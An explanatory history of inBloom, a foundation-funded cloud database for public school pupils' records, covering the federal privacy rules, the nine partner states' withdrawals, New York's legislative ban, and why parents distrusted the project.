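# The collapse of inBloom, the student-data laws that followed, and what they imply for public consent to AI

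## What was inBloom, and what was it meant to do?

inBloom was an American nonprofit organization that built a shared cloud database for the records of public school pupils. States and school districts would put their records into it in one common format, and software companies that a district or state had approved could then draw on them. Two large charities, the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, paid for it with $100 million. The project began in 2011 as the Shared Learning Collaborative. It took its new name at its launch on February 5, 2013, when inBloom (2013) listed nine participating states with more than 11 million pupils. On April 21, 2014, after parents had protested and its partners had withdrawn, its chief executive, Iwan Streichenberger, announced that it would close.

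The name inBloom covered a piece of software, the organization that developed it and a public campaign to fund and promote it, according to *The Legacy of inBloom* (Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan, 2017), a case study that draws on interviews with 18 people involved. Even people close to the project had trouble saying what it was, and early descriptions ranged from a data platform to a tool for teachers to a reform of American schooling.

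### Who holds a pupil's records

A school district keeps its pupils' records in a student information system, the software that handles enrollment, timetables and grades. Most districts get it from a vendor, which often stores the data too. According to *inBloom to Shut Down Amid Growing Data-Privacy Concerns* (Herold, 2014), PowerSchool, then owned by the publisher Pearson, held information on roughly 13 million children. Districts use other programs, often from other companies, to manage special education, school meals, buses and tests.

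Districts pass part of this data up to the state education department, which uses it to publish school report cards, calculate graduation rates and judge schools. From 2001, Congress encouraged states to link each pupil's data from year to year in a statewide longitudinal data system. New York had run one for nearly ten years, partly through contractors, when Slentz (2013) described the state's plans for inBloom in *Education Data Portal Update*, a memo to the board that oversees the state's schools.

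Private companies were handling children's records long before inBloom, but their programs could not exchange them. *InBloom's Collapse Shines Spotlight on Data-Sharing Challenges* (Herold, 2014) reported that staff often had to download records from each program, arrange them in spreadsheets and upload them to a vendor by hand. They had to repeat this process, which could take weeks, for every new vendor. Streichenberger told The Hechinger Report that teachers in one Massachusetts district needed 20 different logins to see their pupils' test results.

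### What federal law allowed

The main federal law on school records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974, or FERPA. It gives parents the right to inspect their child's records and to seek corrections. According to the Department of Education's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) Final Rule* (2008), a school must also obtain signed and dated consent before it discloses personally identifiable information, meaning data that can identify a particular child. Two of the law's exceptions to consent matter here. One covers "school officials" with a legitimate educational interest in a record, and the other covers "authorized representatives" of state and local education authorities who audit or evaluate education programs.

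The Department revised the first exception in *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008), a rule that took effect on January 8, 2009. Under it a school may treat a contractor, consultant or volunteer as a school official on three conditions:

- the outsider does a job for which the school would otherwise use employees;
- the school directly controls how the outsider uses and maintains the records;
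- the outsider obeys FERPA's limits on passing the records on.

The Department said it was only writing down its long-standing reading of the law, though a few commenters thought it had gone beyond the statute. It did bar schools from sharing pupils' data with companies that wanted to sell them things. A school could not, for example, give pupils' ID numbers to an insurer that wanted to offer them cheaper car insurance. Schools must log most disclosures of a pupil's record, but not those to school officials, so a parent who asked for the log would not find the contractors in it.

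The second revision, *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2011), took effect on January 3, 2012. Until then the Department had held that an authorized representative had to be under the education authority's direct control, which in practice meant an employee or a contractor. The revision let a state or district designate any person or organization to evaluate programs from preschool to job training. The Department wanted states to make more use of their longitudinal data systems. It also required a written agreement describing the data and its use, and made explicit that anyone who improperly passed records on could lose access to them for at least five years.

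Campaigners against inBloom came to believe that these changes had made it possible. In its *InBloom background*, the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy blames a weakened FERPA for letting states and schools give out records without parents' knowledge. The rules only partly support this. The Forum for Youth Investment (2018) explains that the 2011 change mainly helped bodies that were neither employees nor contractors, such as state health and human services departments. inBloom worked under contract for states and districts, and contractors could probably get the records lawfully under the older reading too. No one disputes that parents had no say under either version. New York's officials wrote that they knew of no duty to offer an opt-out, which would let parents have their child's data left out on request.

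### How the system worked

A state or district first extracted records from its own databases. Companies offered ready-made connectors for this, and *New Partnership Aims To Leverage Student Data for Customized Learning* (THE Journal, 2013) describes a free one from the startup LearnSprout. The records then went into inBloom's common format, so that an absence or a test score looked the same whichever program it came from. inBloom encrypted the records and stored them on servers rented from Amazon, keeping each client's records separate. Slentz told New York's board that inBloom would never combine data across states and would not create a national database.

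The last step was to open the store to other software through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands that one program uses to request data from another. Because the API was the same everywhere, a company could write one connection and use it in every district that chose its product. Developers practised on a separate store of data about invented pupils, as inBloom explained in The Hechinger Report's *Privacy, big data and education*. inBloom also let lessons be labelled by subject, grade and learning standard, so that a program could find ones that covered what a pupil found difficult. Goalbook, a small company, told Education Week (2013) that it would use these labels to help special education teachers find suitable lessons quickly.

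Under New York's plan, a teacher would log in once to open a "dashboard" showing each pupil's grades, attendance, disciplinary history and test scores, including scores from the child's previous districts. Some versions would recommend lessons, and the system would flag pupils whose attendance or grades suggested trouble. Parents, and pupils from sixth grade up, would see much of the same information. Each district would choose one of three dashboards, all made by private companies under contract to the state.

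When asked who controlled the data, Streichenberger said it was "controlled by districts and states." In New York, the state supplied the basic records, and either the state or a district could authorize a company to use them. Districts controlled whatever they chose to add. A superintendent who opposed inBloom therefore had much less power over the records than Streichenberger's answer suggested.

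### What it could hold, and at what price

inBloom's format had room for more than 400 kinds of information about a pupil. Critics went through the list and published the most alarming entries. Common Dreams (2013) picked out "Pregnant Teen," "Foster Care" and "Removed by Child Protective Services." NYC Public School Parents' *inBloom's student and teacher data* (2013) pointed to disciplinary entries that included whether a school had reported an incident to the police, and to fields for the latitude and longitude of a teacher's home.

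Districts could leave fields in the format empty, though. Ellevation, a company that had taken part in the launch demonstrations, makes this point in *Data Integration Lessons from inBloom* and guesses that very few districts would have shared data on family relationships or discipline. That guess looks too low, since New York planned to supply dates of out-of-school suspensions. The state also planned to supply demographic details, parents' contact information, enrollment, program participation, absences, course results and state test scores, but no Social Security numbers. *Everything You Wanted to Know About inBloom* (Ravitch, 2013) reports that Leonie Haimson, the New York parent who led the campaign against inBloom, found more items in the state's data dictionary, including whether a family received public assistance and when a child born abroad had entered the country.

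*K-12 student database jazzes tech startups, spooks parents* (2013), a Reuters report in eSchool News, described a database that had run for three months and already held files on millions of children, some with Social Security numbers and some with notes on hobbies and attitudes toward school. inBloom replied to such reports that it knew of no district using Social Security numbers, and that it would store whatever a state or district thought relevant. The contents therefore depended on what each state or district chose to include, and parents could not learn what was stored from inBloom's published format.

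Foundation money paid for inBloom's start, after which it expected to charge $2 to $5 per student. Its representatives sometimes added that the price would depend on how many users signed up. If all 11 million pupils in the nine states had been enrolled, its income would have been $22 million to $55 million.

### Why it was so large

The Gates Foundation's goal was personalized learning, which uses detailed data on each pupil's progress to adjust their lessons. Bill Gates saw one-to-one tutoring as the ideal and hoped software could bring it to ordinary classrooms. In 2011 his foundation granted the Shared Learning Collaborative $83.3 million for one year's work.

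Much of inBloom's design came from Wireless Generation, an education software company. In 2008 two of its executives, Larry Berger and David Stevenson, argued in the paper *Slow Entry, Distant Exit* that new firms could hardly break into the school market because there were too many districts to sell to and three publishers controlled almost 85 percent of textbook sales. They proposed that buyers form consortia and share open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. By 2010 the company had a plan, code-named "Baselayer", for a data warehouse with banks of lessons and test questions attached, and this plan became inBloom.

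Race to the Top, a $4.35 billion federal grant program that ran from 2010 to 2015, also rewarded states for building data systems to support teaching. New York had to provide a portal with dashboards as a condition of its award, and it used inBloom as the portal's underlying data system. Sharren Bates, inBloom's chief product officer, told Bulger and colleagues that without Race to the Top she would not have tried to work with states and districts together.

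Bates also defended the size on technical grounds. She argued that vendors would not rebuild their products for something that might not last, so inBloom had to prove that it could work at full scale. "You can't build half a boat," she said. Vendors of student information systems had another reason to hold back, because managing student data was part of what they sold and inBloom would have come between them and that data. James Peterson, the technology chief of the Bloomington district in Illinois, urged inBloom to adopt a smaller design that would let districts run copies on their own servers. He recalled being told that there would not be 50 versions around the country. Streichenberger said afterwards that he was more used to starting with a minimal product and growing from there.

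### The New York precedent

inBloom's planners had a recent example to learn from, and several of them had worked on it or studied it. In 2007 New York City awarded IBM an $81 million contract for the Achievement Reporting and Innovation System, or ARIS, which Wireless Generation helped to develop and later managed. ARIS gathered data from the city's separate databases so that teachers and principals could follow pupils' progress and swap ideas. Bates had worked on it for the city. Stacey Childress, who led the Gates Foundation's education work when the foundation took up Baselayer, had written a Harvard case study that presented ARIS favorably.

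ARIS opened in October 2008, and few teachers took to it. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report* (2012) found that fewer than half of the city's educators had logged in between April and June 2011. In the busiest month of that school year, when parent-teacher conferences took place, about 17 percent of school-based staff used it. Of the 304 teachers and principals who answered a survey question about using other systems, 64 percent said they used them instead of ARIS or alongside it. The auditors concluded that the city had no effective way to tell whether ARIS improved pupils' results.

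City officials attacked the survey, to which only 379 of 25,515 educators had replied. The comptroller's office answered that 379 is a large enough sample for a population of that size. That would be true of a random sample, but more than 98 percent of those asked did not reply, and those who did may have been the ones with complaints. The login counts are better evidence, although the auditors found discrepancies in the usage reports too. Officials pointed out that total staff use had risen by 90 percent since 2008, but most of the recent growth came from administrators outside schools. Use among school staff had risen by less than 1 percent in the last year.

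By July 2012 the city was preparing to replace ARIS with the state's portal, which Colvin and Zimmer (2012), in *City's $80M Student Data System To Be Replaced by State Portal*, called nearly identical. The experience with ARIS suggests that putting records in one place does not by itself get teachers to use them. inBloom planned to have outside developers compete to build tools that teachers wanted. It closed before the tools were in wide use, so it is unknown whether the developers would have succeeded.

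### The case for inBloom

The best argument for inBloom is that it would have replaced a worse system. Each of New York's 693 districts had to do its own legal and technical checks on vendors and pay to fit every new product to its own databases. Because switching meant paying again, districts tended to keep what they had. In the memo, Slentz argued that common standards would let products work "out of the box," which would cut costs and make it easier to drop a bad one. Small companies would gain most, since they could not afford hundreds of custom connections. By the day inBloom launched, 21 companies had announced plans to build for it. Because its code was open, a state would also depend less on a single supplier.

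Some parents saw a benefit for themselves. Olga Garcia-Kaplan, a New York mother who worked in data science, doubted inBloom at first but came to support it because it would have let her see information the school held about her children.

On security, Bates told Education Week that districts had for decades kept the same data in unlocked filing cabinets or emailed it in spreadsheets. Robert Moore, a consultant who had helped to write a privacy guide for school technology officers, praised inBloom's protections, and the former technology chief of Jefferson County, a pilot district in Colorado, said that an independent review had confirmed their strength. Opponents quoted a line from inBloom's privacy policy, later removed, that it "cannot guarantee the security of the information." Any honest provider could have written that, and the stronger objection is scale. A security failure in one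 district endangers that district's pupils, but a failure in New York's part of the store could have exposed the records of 2.7 million. inBloom may well have been safer than the typical district and still have made the worst possible breach larger.

The economic argument for inBloom depended on scale. Vendors adapt to a common standard if enough customers use it, and a price of a few dollars per child could support a $100 million system only if millions of children were in it. Michael Horn, who sat on inBloom's board, wrote in Education Next's *inBloom's Collapse Offers Lessons For Innovation In Education* that the organization first planned to sell to states, found that this would not work, and had to win over districts one by one, with high running costs and no large revenue commitments. It therefore needed to keep the partners it had.

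## How did inBloom lose its nine states?

In January 2013, the month before its launch, inBloom counted nine partner states with more than 11 million pupils, but the states' involvement varied widely. New York planned to submit every pupil's records. Four states had picked one or two districts for a trial, Louisiana used the system for a single program, and three states had no definite plans. *InBloom Sputters Amid Concerns About Privacy of Student Data* (Kamisar, 2014) lists where each state stood a year later, and *Student privacy issue arises with national record database*, a May 2013 Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor, gives the plans for Illinois.

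| State | What it planned | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | Statewide, to check course applications | Superintendent withdrew the data, April 2013 |
| Delaware, Georgia, Kentucky | Nothing definite | Officials denied any commitment, May 2013 |
| North Carolina | Guilford County, 74,000 pupils | District left, August 2013 |
| Colorado | Jefferson County, 86,000 pupils | School board left, November 2013 |
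| Illinois | Two test districts, then 35 with half a million pupils | State made it optional; Chicago declined, November 2013 |
| Massachusetts | Everett, 6,700 pupils | Trial ended and the state went no further |
| New York | All 2.7 million pupils | Legislature barred it, April 2014 |

Excluding Louisiana, these plans covered about 3.4 million pupils, four in five of them in New York. Losing a state with few pupils could still harm inBloom because, as Bulger and colleagues note, people came to judge its progress by the number of states supporting it.

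### Louisiana and the states that had never joined

inBloom had expected to spend the year after its launch building secure services and courting customers, as Madda (2014), in *Where inBloom Wilted*, recalled. It lost its first state after ten weeks.

Louisiana stored basic details such as pupils' names, sexes and birth dates in inBloom. It used them to check parents' applications to Course Choice, a state program that let pupils enroll in courses run by outside institutions. The state board of education heard testimony about the arrangement on April 17, 2013. John White, the state superintendent, had defended it, comparing it to parking a car in a garage. Education Week (2013) reported that he changed his position a day after repeating his support to the board.

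John White told his board of education by email that he was withdrawing Louisiana's student data from inBloom because some parents were worried and because the state had not yet discussed data storage in depth with the board or the public (reproduced in NYC Public School Parents, *John White's letter to his Board of Education*, 2013). He did not say that anything had gone wrong. Lottie Beebe, a board member, told a local newspaper, "I'm confused," according to Ujifusa's *John White Withdraws Louisiana Student Data from inBloom* (2013).

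Streichenberger told the remaining districts that Louisiana had only paused, and that the pause would help the state replace Social Security numbers with random ID numbers. Bulger and colleagues found conflicting reports on whether Social Security numbers had gone into inBloom, and inBloom maintained that it had never granted the waiver a state needed to use them. White told Ujifusa that he didn't know what "pause" meant. American Press' *BESE to review student data storage and sharing* (2013) reported that by June 19 White had ended the agreement and the board had agreed to set up a task force on how the state stored and shared pupils' data.

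In May, John Barge, Georgia's school superintendent, assured parents at a town hall meeting that he would not share pupils' data with inBloom. On May 29 Reuters reported that officials in Georgia, Kentucky and Delaware, which inBloom had listed as partners, said they had never made a commitment and did not intend to take part. Georgia had asked inBloom to remove its name from the list. Adam Gaber, inBloom's spokesman, conceded the original list had been "confusing" and said the website now had a corrected one.

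These officials had a motive to play down any earlier interest, since by then parents were protesting in several states. As late as April, Ujifusa had described all three as due to start pilot programs that year. But none of them had named a district, and inBloom may have listed them in good faith. Its planned library of lessons and test questions required no pupil data. Some states, including Georgia, wanted the library without the database and later joined forces to build a library of their own. The Council of Chief State School Officers, the association of state education heads that had given inBloom much of its early credibility, also narrowed its support to the library. The three states had probably shown interest in part of the project, and inBloom had counted that as partnership. Listing six states at launch would have been more accurate and would have spared inBloom three apparent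 defections in one day.

Guilford County, the only pilot district in North Carolina, announced on August 1 that it would not go ahead with inBloom, without giving reasons. Massachusetts never formally left. Jeff Wulfson, its deputy education commissioner, had told Reuters that the work was still at the research stage and that the state wanted to be sure the data would be as safe in inBloom as anywhere else. The trial in Everett ended, and by January 2014 the state had not decided what to do next.

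Parent opposition does not explain every loss. Illinois had shifted its effort toward its own system, and its state board made inBloom optional for districts. Chicago, with 404,000 pupils, then declined to use it in November 2013. Its spokeswoman, Becky Carroll, said the district could manage its own data and did not need an outside company. If the half million pupils in the Illinois plan included Chicago's, that decision removed most of them.

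### Jefferson County, Colorado

Jefferson County, in the Denver suburbs, is the strongest counterexample to the view that inBloom failed because nobody explained it. The district made videos about the project that Peterson, Bloomington's technology chief, was still using years later. It held board study sessions and an "innovation tour" to describe the benefits. Teachers, some of them union officers, asked the board to support the pilot. Greg Mortimer, the district's chief information officer, said that when teachers previewed the dashboard, the question he heard most was whether they could have it in their classrooms the next day.

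Public opposition began in March 2013, when a parent, Rachael Stickland, spoke to the school board about privacy and security. Mortimer estimated that there were about 50 persistent critics and described them as opposed to national education reform in general, according to Herold's (2014) *In Colorado, a 'Surreal' Experience With inBloom and Angry Parents*. Mortimer spent so much time at meetings and on the phone with parents that he had to do his technical work at night. The superintendent, Cynthia Stevenson, also said the critics were not a majority. Bulger and colleagues interviewed both officials but none of the county's opponents. Education Week (2017) observed that most of the administrators, company staff and former inBloom employees in Bulger's study focused on the project's potential benefits.

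Paula Noonan, who sat on the school board at the time, told the story differently in *What election day meant for data and privacy in schools* (Noonan, 2013). In her account, criticism grew when the district would not disclose which personal data it would send to inBloom. The district then agreed to withhold disciplinary records and not to sell data, but it insisted on including the medical details in special education plans and did not rule out sharing data with companies. So the district had explained very well how teachers would benefit but had been slow to tell parents which data it would share.

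On November 5 three candidates endorsed by the county Republican Party won a majority on the five-member board. Two days later, before the winners had taken their seats, the board voted to leave inBloom, and Stevenson announced her retirement at the same meeting. Kamisar (2013) reported in *Student Privacy Concerns Prompt Colo. District to Dump inBloom* that the outgoing board's vote was unanimous. Lesley Dahlkemper, its president, still called the technology promising but said many parents felt anxious about keeping their children's data on outside servers. Noonan gave the election as the reason.

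The vote was at best weak evidence of what the county thought about inBloom, because the same ballot carried a $950 million statewide tax increase for schools, which 65.3 percent of the county's voters rejected. Chalkbeat's *Jeffco superintendent announces retirement* (2013) reports a former board member's opinion that opposing the tax helped the three winners, but it quotes no poll on inBloom. The three won comfortably, although their opponents outspent them. Their victory left the pilot with few defenders on the board.

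The board told its staff to carry on with the dashboard and to look into keeping the data on the district's own servers. Stevenson expected a new plan to take at least six months to work out. On November 13 Robert Hammond, Colorado's education commissioner, ended the state's contract too, because Jefferson County had been its only pilot. In a statement printed by Chalkbeat (2013), he said that he still believed such a system would benefit pupils but that the project was not a priority for his department.

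### New York

That left New York as the only state that still planned to use inBloom fully. It was also the state most closely tied to inBloom, because its contracts required the companies building its data portal to make their products work with inBloom, and every school that received Race to the Top money had to take part in the portal.

In September 2013, two of the three leading Democratic candidates for mayor of New York City, which had 1.1 million pupils, came out against sharing the data. One was Bill de Blasio, the eventual winner, who promised to "stop this needless invasion of privacy." Before his election he also wrote to John King, the state education commissioner, and to the city's schools chancellor to demand that the sharing stop and that no data be released without parents' consent.

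Because of the grant condition, districts outside the city could protest by returning the money. The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *inBloom Newsclips*, a list of headlines, records Pleasantville, Hyde Park and Spackenkill leaving Race to the Top within a week in late October. Others followed, though Wappingers stayed in despite protests from parents. By the end of the year about 40 districts, fewer than 6 percent of the state's total, had formally asked the state to let them out of inBloom. But in a December poll of the state's school board members, 75 percent opposed the plan.

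Returning the money did not get a district's records back. Pearl River gave up its grant, and its superintendent then told inBloom to delete the data on its 2,700 pupils. inBloom refused, saying that its agreement was with the state and only the state could decide. It is also unclear how much data New York had sent by then. EdSurge (2013) reported in November that the state had uploaded records for 90 percent of its pupils, yet in January officials put off uploading until at least April, and in February until the summer. After inBloom refused Pearl River's request, opponents could stop the state only through the courts or the legislature.

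Twelve New York City parents sued on November 13. They asked the court to cancel the contract, order the destruction of any records already transferred, forbid the release of identifiable data without parents' consent and stop further uploads to outside companies. Justice Thomas Breslin dismissed their petition in a decision dated February 5, 2014. *Judge Dismisses New York Parents' Lawsuit Against inBloom* (Herold, 2014) describes his reasoning. New York's privacy law let an agency disclose personal information when its duties required it. Breslin found that the portal served the education department's duties and that the department could hire a company to run it. He called the worries about hacking "significant" but accepted that the state had taken precautions. He relied in part on an affidavit from the state's side, which stated that the new system could support more security features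 than the districts' own systems.

The department had only to show a reasonable basis for its decision, a lenient test that did not require Breslin to decide whether the plan was wise or whether parents should have had a choice. Leonie Haimson, whose organization Class Size Matters had helped the plaintiffs, called his reasoning "slipshod and circular" and said they would keep fighting in the legislature.

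Legislators could stop the plan because they disliked it, even though it was lawful, and they had been moving toward doing so for months. In 2013 the Assembly, the lower house, unanimously passed two bills to curb outside companies' access to student data. Its education committee questioned King about inBloom in November. inBloom did not attend, and the committee's chair, Catherine Nolan, threatened it with a subpoena. In early December John Flanagan, who chaired the Senate's education committee, introduced a bill to delay the transfer by a year and reduce the records it covered, Newsday reported.

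Next, Nolan (2013) wrote to King on December 16, in a letter that 50 other Assembly members also signed. She quoted the Pleasantville superintendent, Mary Fox Alter, who had told the committee that planning lessons from isolated pieces of data about a child was dangerous. Nolan wrote that the department should not give the data to inBloom, "especially not at this time." The Assembly's speaker, Sheldon Silver, endorsed the letter when he and Nolan released it three days later (New York State Assembly, *Speaker Silver, Assembly Democrats Call on State Education Department to Suspend Plan*, 2013). The letter carried weight because Assembly Democrats chose the members of the Board of Regents, which oversaw King's department, according to a message from Haimson published by Ravitch (2013). The department replied that it had the "strongest confidence" in the system's security.

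The teachers' unions joined the opposition the same month. The United Federation of Teachers, which represents most of New York City's teachers, called on the state to end the contract. Its vice president, Catalina Fortino, told the Assembly committee that the union did not oppose collecting pupil data, which she called a valuable tool. She objected to releasing identifiable details in 400 categories and sharing them with private companies. NYSUT (2013), the statewide teachers' union, applauded the letter and was already working with parents' groups for stronger privacy laws.

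On February 4, 2014, the day before the date on Breslin's decision, leaders in both chambers called for a delay. Chalkbeat (2014) reported that Silver and Nolan wanted an indefinite delay, while Flanagan and two other senators wanted one year. They attached the request to a larger demand about the Common Core, national standards in English and mathematics that New York had introduced along with new tests and teacher evaluations. inBloom testified in Albany on February 28, too late to change many minds. On March 5 the Assembly voted 121 to 10 for a bill that would have delayed the use of test results in decisions about pupils and teachers. It would also have barred the department from sharing data with certain vendors until July 2015, according to the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Speaker Sheldon Silver and Education Committee Chair Catherine Nolan Announce Passage* (2014). Some of those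 121 votes may have been mainly about testing, so the two unanimous votes of 2013 are better evidence that privacy had support of its own.

A state panel on the Common Core also advised New York to halt the partnership, calling it a distraction. By then the state was choosing between a pause and a complete break. The state budget that passed on April 1 barred the department from giving identifiable data to companies like inBloom, and Chalkbeat reported that it required the state to end the relationship.

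inBloom planned to begin charging in 2015, and New York alone would have brought in between $5.4 million and $13.5 million a year. Without New York, inBloom had no large customer left. On April 21 Streichenberger wrote to supporters that he would wind the organization down over the coming months. He blamed "misunderstandings" in New York and general fears about the misuse of data, and said inBloom protected pupils' records better than the systems already in use. He also admitted that building public acceptance would take more time and money than anyone had anticipated.

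## Why did parents distrust inBloom, and how did the distrust spread?

Opponents were right in their central complaint that New York intended to hand over the records without asking parents. People working for the project had written that complaint down more than three months before the launch. In his closing letter, Streichenberger blamed misunderstandings, and there were some. Opponents repeated false claims, and many did not know how much of their children's data private companies already held.

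### What parents objected to

Woyke (2013) reported in *NYC Parents Raise Questions About InBloom* that the lack of parental consent angered Leonie Haimson more than anything else about the project. This objection did not depend on how safe the system was, because a parent could accept that inBloom protected data better than a school district and still want to be asked for consent.

In October 2012, the civil liberties lawyer Norman Siegel and a group of parents formally demanded that New York publish its agreement, hold hearings, notify every family and let parents refuse, according to Class Size Matters' *Letter to NYS Officials Questioning Legality of Providing Confidential Student Data* (2012). Siegel made the demand in a letter to the state's attorney general and the Board of Regents. In the December 2013 poll of New York's school board members, 78 percent said parents should be able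 to opt out, slightly more than the share who opposed the plan itself. Jefferson County offered an opt-out in September 2013, six months into the dispute there, and left inBloom in November. It is unknown whether the same offer at the start would have satisfied its parents.

Other objections concerned disability and medical records. Stephen Boese, who ran the state's Learning Disabilities Association, argued that only pupils or their parents had the right to disclose a learning disability, because people with one still face discrimination. In the May 2013 Reuters report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, Karen Sprowal, the mother of a boy with special needs, said she was terrified that records of his medical treatment would stay in the cloud indefinitely.

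Some parents feared a breach, and Siegel asked what remedy they would have if one happened. Officials had no good answer. The Supreme Court had held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that FERPA does not let parents sue over a disclosure. Haimson also read New York's agreement as freeing the Gates Foundation from liability.

A related fear was lasting harm. Haimson told parents that a leak could damage their children's "prospects for life." Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote in an October 2013 letter, reproduced by 4LAKids (2013), that parents' loss of control could have "longstanding consequences" for pupils. Opponents never identified a child whom inBloom had harmed. They could hardly have done so, since the system barely ran and the harm they feared was a college or employer seeing an old disciplinary note years later.

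The critics were partly right about commercial use. inBloom did not sell data, and New York City's education department denied that any vendor would own it. Bill Fitzgerald, a former teacher who followed the project closely, told Madda that the claim that vendors paid inBloom for data was false and had confused many parents. But he also said that inBloom had aimed its launch almost entirely at vendors rather than schools, which encouraged the belief that its purpose was to supply companies with data. At the time of the launch conference, a manager at one software company told Reuters that inBloom would be "a huge win for us." Rachael Stickland, the Jefferson County parent, objected that companies would use children's data to develop products and then market them to the same children. Her description of the business inBloom hoped to encourage was fair, although its supporters would have added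 that the products might help the children.

The remaining objection was to the people behind the project. In 2010 Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation paid $360 million for 90 percent of Wireless Generation. Education Week (2010) reported that Murdoch at the time called American schooling a "$500 billion sector" awaiting transformation. He hired Joel Klein, the New York City schools chancellor who had commissioned ARIS, to run his education business. In July 2011 a scandal over phone hacking by Murdoch's British journalists reached Parliament. On August 25 Thomas DiNapoli, New York's state comptroller, refused to approve a no-bid contract for Wireless Generation to build a state data system, citing the continuing revelations about News Corporation.

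Four months later the Regents approved a plan to put the data into the Shared Learning Collaborative. Wireless Generation was building that system too, and the Gates Foundation was paying for it. Parents concluded that the state had revived a project its own comptroller had stopped. inBloom's staff had told Haimson that Wireless Generation would neither store the data nor own the software, so any parents who thought Murdoch's company would hold the records were mistaken. Fitzgerald still thought the combination of Gates, Murdoch and Klein had kept inBloom from getting a fair hearing.

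Teachers had reason to be suspicious. Julie Cavanagh, a special education teacher in Brooklyn, feared that a national database might serve as a blacklist. She recalled that after the city released ratings of individual teachers, Murdoch's *New York Post* published them and tracked down some of the teachers with low scores.

### From one blog to a national campaign

Bulger and colleagues date Haimson's first article on the project, a *Huffington Post* piece, to October 2011 in their text but to August 9, 2011 in a footnote. The footnote is almost certainly right, because *Unholy alliance between Murdoch, Klein and Bill Gates* (NYC Public School Parents, 2011) shows that she had published the article on her blog on August 3, the day the Gates Foundation announced the project. On August 4 a Chicago educator's blog, Schooling in the Ownership Society (2011), took up the same theme, and AFT New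 Jersey, a teachers' union site, later carried her piece.

In that first post, Haimson attacked the choice of Wireless Generation, predicted that the system would fail as ARIS had, and said that teachers needed smaller classes. She wrote very little about privacy, warning only in the closing lines that such systems had "huge potentials for abuse," and she did not mention consent. The records show that suspicion of the sponsors came first and the demand for consent about a year later, although Bulger and colleagues say the opposition's central message about data was largely unchanged from the start. This order does not make the later objection insincere, but it helps explain who passed the story on, since the first people to listen were already fighting Gates and Klein over testing and school closures.

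For the next seventeen months the dispute stayed mostly in New York. On January 18, 2013, Haimson's organization, Class Size Matters, issued a fact sheet for parents in all nine states, and the education historian Diane Ravitch reprinted it the next day on her widely read blog. The story reached the general public on March 4, when the education technology conference opened in Austin and Reuters published its report. Hundreds of New York parents used the Class Size Matters website to send letters refusing consent, and a columnist in The Hechinger Report wrote that Brooklyn parents' email lists were "going wild."

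The story then crossed the political spectrum in about two weeks. The left-wing blog Crooks and Liars (2013) quoted the Reuters report on March 5. On March 15, a conservative column in The Patriot Post, *Time to Opt Out of Creepy Fed Ed Data Mining Racket* (2013), linked data sharing to the Common Core and urged parents to opt out. By March 20, the story had reached the Graham County Tea Party Patriots (2013), a local group in the movement against big government.

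These groups agreed on little else, but they were already fighting the same education policies. Education Week (2013) described how the progressive Parents Across America and the conservative Heritage Foundation both came to oppose the Common Core. People on the left feared a corporate takeover of public schools, while people on the right feared a federal one. inBloom could alarm both, because a billionaire's foundation paid for it and a federal grant program had encouraged states to use it. In June, a left-leaning columnist in Education Week (2013) called the substance of the Tea Party's criticism "solid" and listed data sharing first. The same month, the American Federation of Teachers, which supported the Common Core, questioned inBloom in a statement quoted in Save Seattle Schools' *Education and Strange Bedfellow* (2013).

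Local people spread much of the distrust. In Louisiana, bloggers and parents used public records requests to find out what John White had agreed to, as Haimson wrote in a post republished by Big Education Ape (2013). Stevenson, the Jefferson County superintendent, recalled that opposition there began with one mother and spread to a couple of schools with very active parents. Her technology chief thought the Tea Party had used inBloom to win control of the school board. One interviewee told Bulger and colleagues about friends in New York who met people handing out flyers against inBloom at their son's first back-to-school night in kindergarten.

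The campaigners also sought out politicians early. A New York bill to restrict vendors' sharing of pupils' data, introduced in March 2013, had 38 co-sponsors in the Assembly within two weeks. On April 29 Haimson held a town hall meeting in Brooklyn. The meeting's sponsors included state legislators from both parties, eight local parent councils, a disability group and Bill de Blasio, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *Town hall on student privacy contracts* (2013). About 150 people came, including two members of the Board of Regents. Haimson ended the meeting by telling the audience which bills to ask their legislators to support.

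Some claims became exaggerated as people repeated them. The Common Core did not require schools to put children's personal information into a database, but The New American, a right-wing magazine, told readers that it did. New York had, however, included both the standards and a student database in its Race to the Top plan. Several writers called inBloom a national database, although it kept each state's records separate.

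By June 2014 both the American Civil Liberties Union and the American Legislative Exchange Council, an organization of conservative legislators, were pressing for more protection of student data, according to a Politico report quoted in Engaging Parents in School's *Big Brother* (2014). Their involvement showed that the people who had dismissed the campaign as a fringe movement were wrong.

### How officials answered

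Much of what the public knows about the officials' side comes from emails between New York's education department and the Gates Foundation. Haimson requested them under the state's freedom of information law in 2013 and received them in December 2014. She chose which extracts to publish and added her own commentary, but the extracts are in the officials' own words.

On October 20, 2012, Haimson went to an event in New York where the Shared Learning Collaborative was trying to attract software developers. Sharren Bates told her that districts would decide which data to share, and that parents did not have to be notified or asked for consent. Genevieve Haas, a public relations consultant for the project, reported the conversation to officials that day. In her email, published by NYC Public School Parents (2016), Haas wrote that Haimson and the parents she spoke for "do not trust the district,"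 and that Haimson wanted the project to accept a moral responsibility, beyond its legal one, to tell parents what the district did with the data.

That was an accurate account of the objection. But Haas also wrote that Haimson's "lack of technical knowledge" made it hard for her to see how data could personalize teaching, and proposed developing simpler language. Haas treated a dispute about who should decide as partly a failure to understand the technology, and later replies had the same fault.

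In January 2013 an aide to the governor told Haimson that the education department would not meet parents but would answer written questions within five business days. She sent 16, and the department declined to answer any, according to her timeline on NYC Public School Parents. On March 8 she, Siegel and others asked Michele Cahill of the Carnegie Corporation, who was planning inBloom's long-term governance, to appoint at least one parent to its board. Cahill refused. In April John King, the education commissioner, replied by letter to about 800 parents who had written to him. He promised strict privacy protections but did not use the word "inBloom."

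inBloom and the Gates Foundation declined to attend the April town hall. Two state officials came but would not take questions, and a parent shouted that this was an outrage before the meeting had begun. That left Adina Lopatin, a New York City education official, to answer alone. She explained that two provisions of FERPA allowed the arrangement, and that the state would supply only some of the data inBloom could hold. She also disclosed that the state had already sent data to inBloom, when the audience had thought it was still preparing to. In November King testified that the records sent so far had no names attached, which might have calmed some of those parents if he had said it in April.

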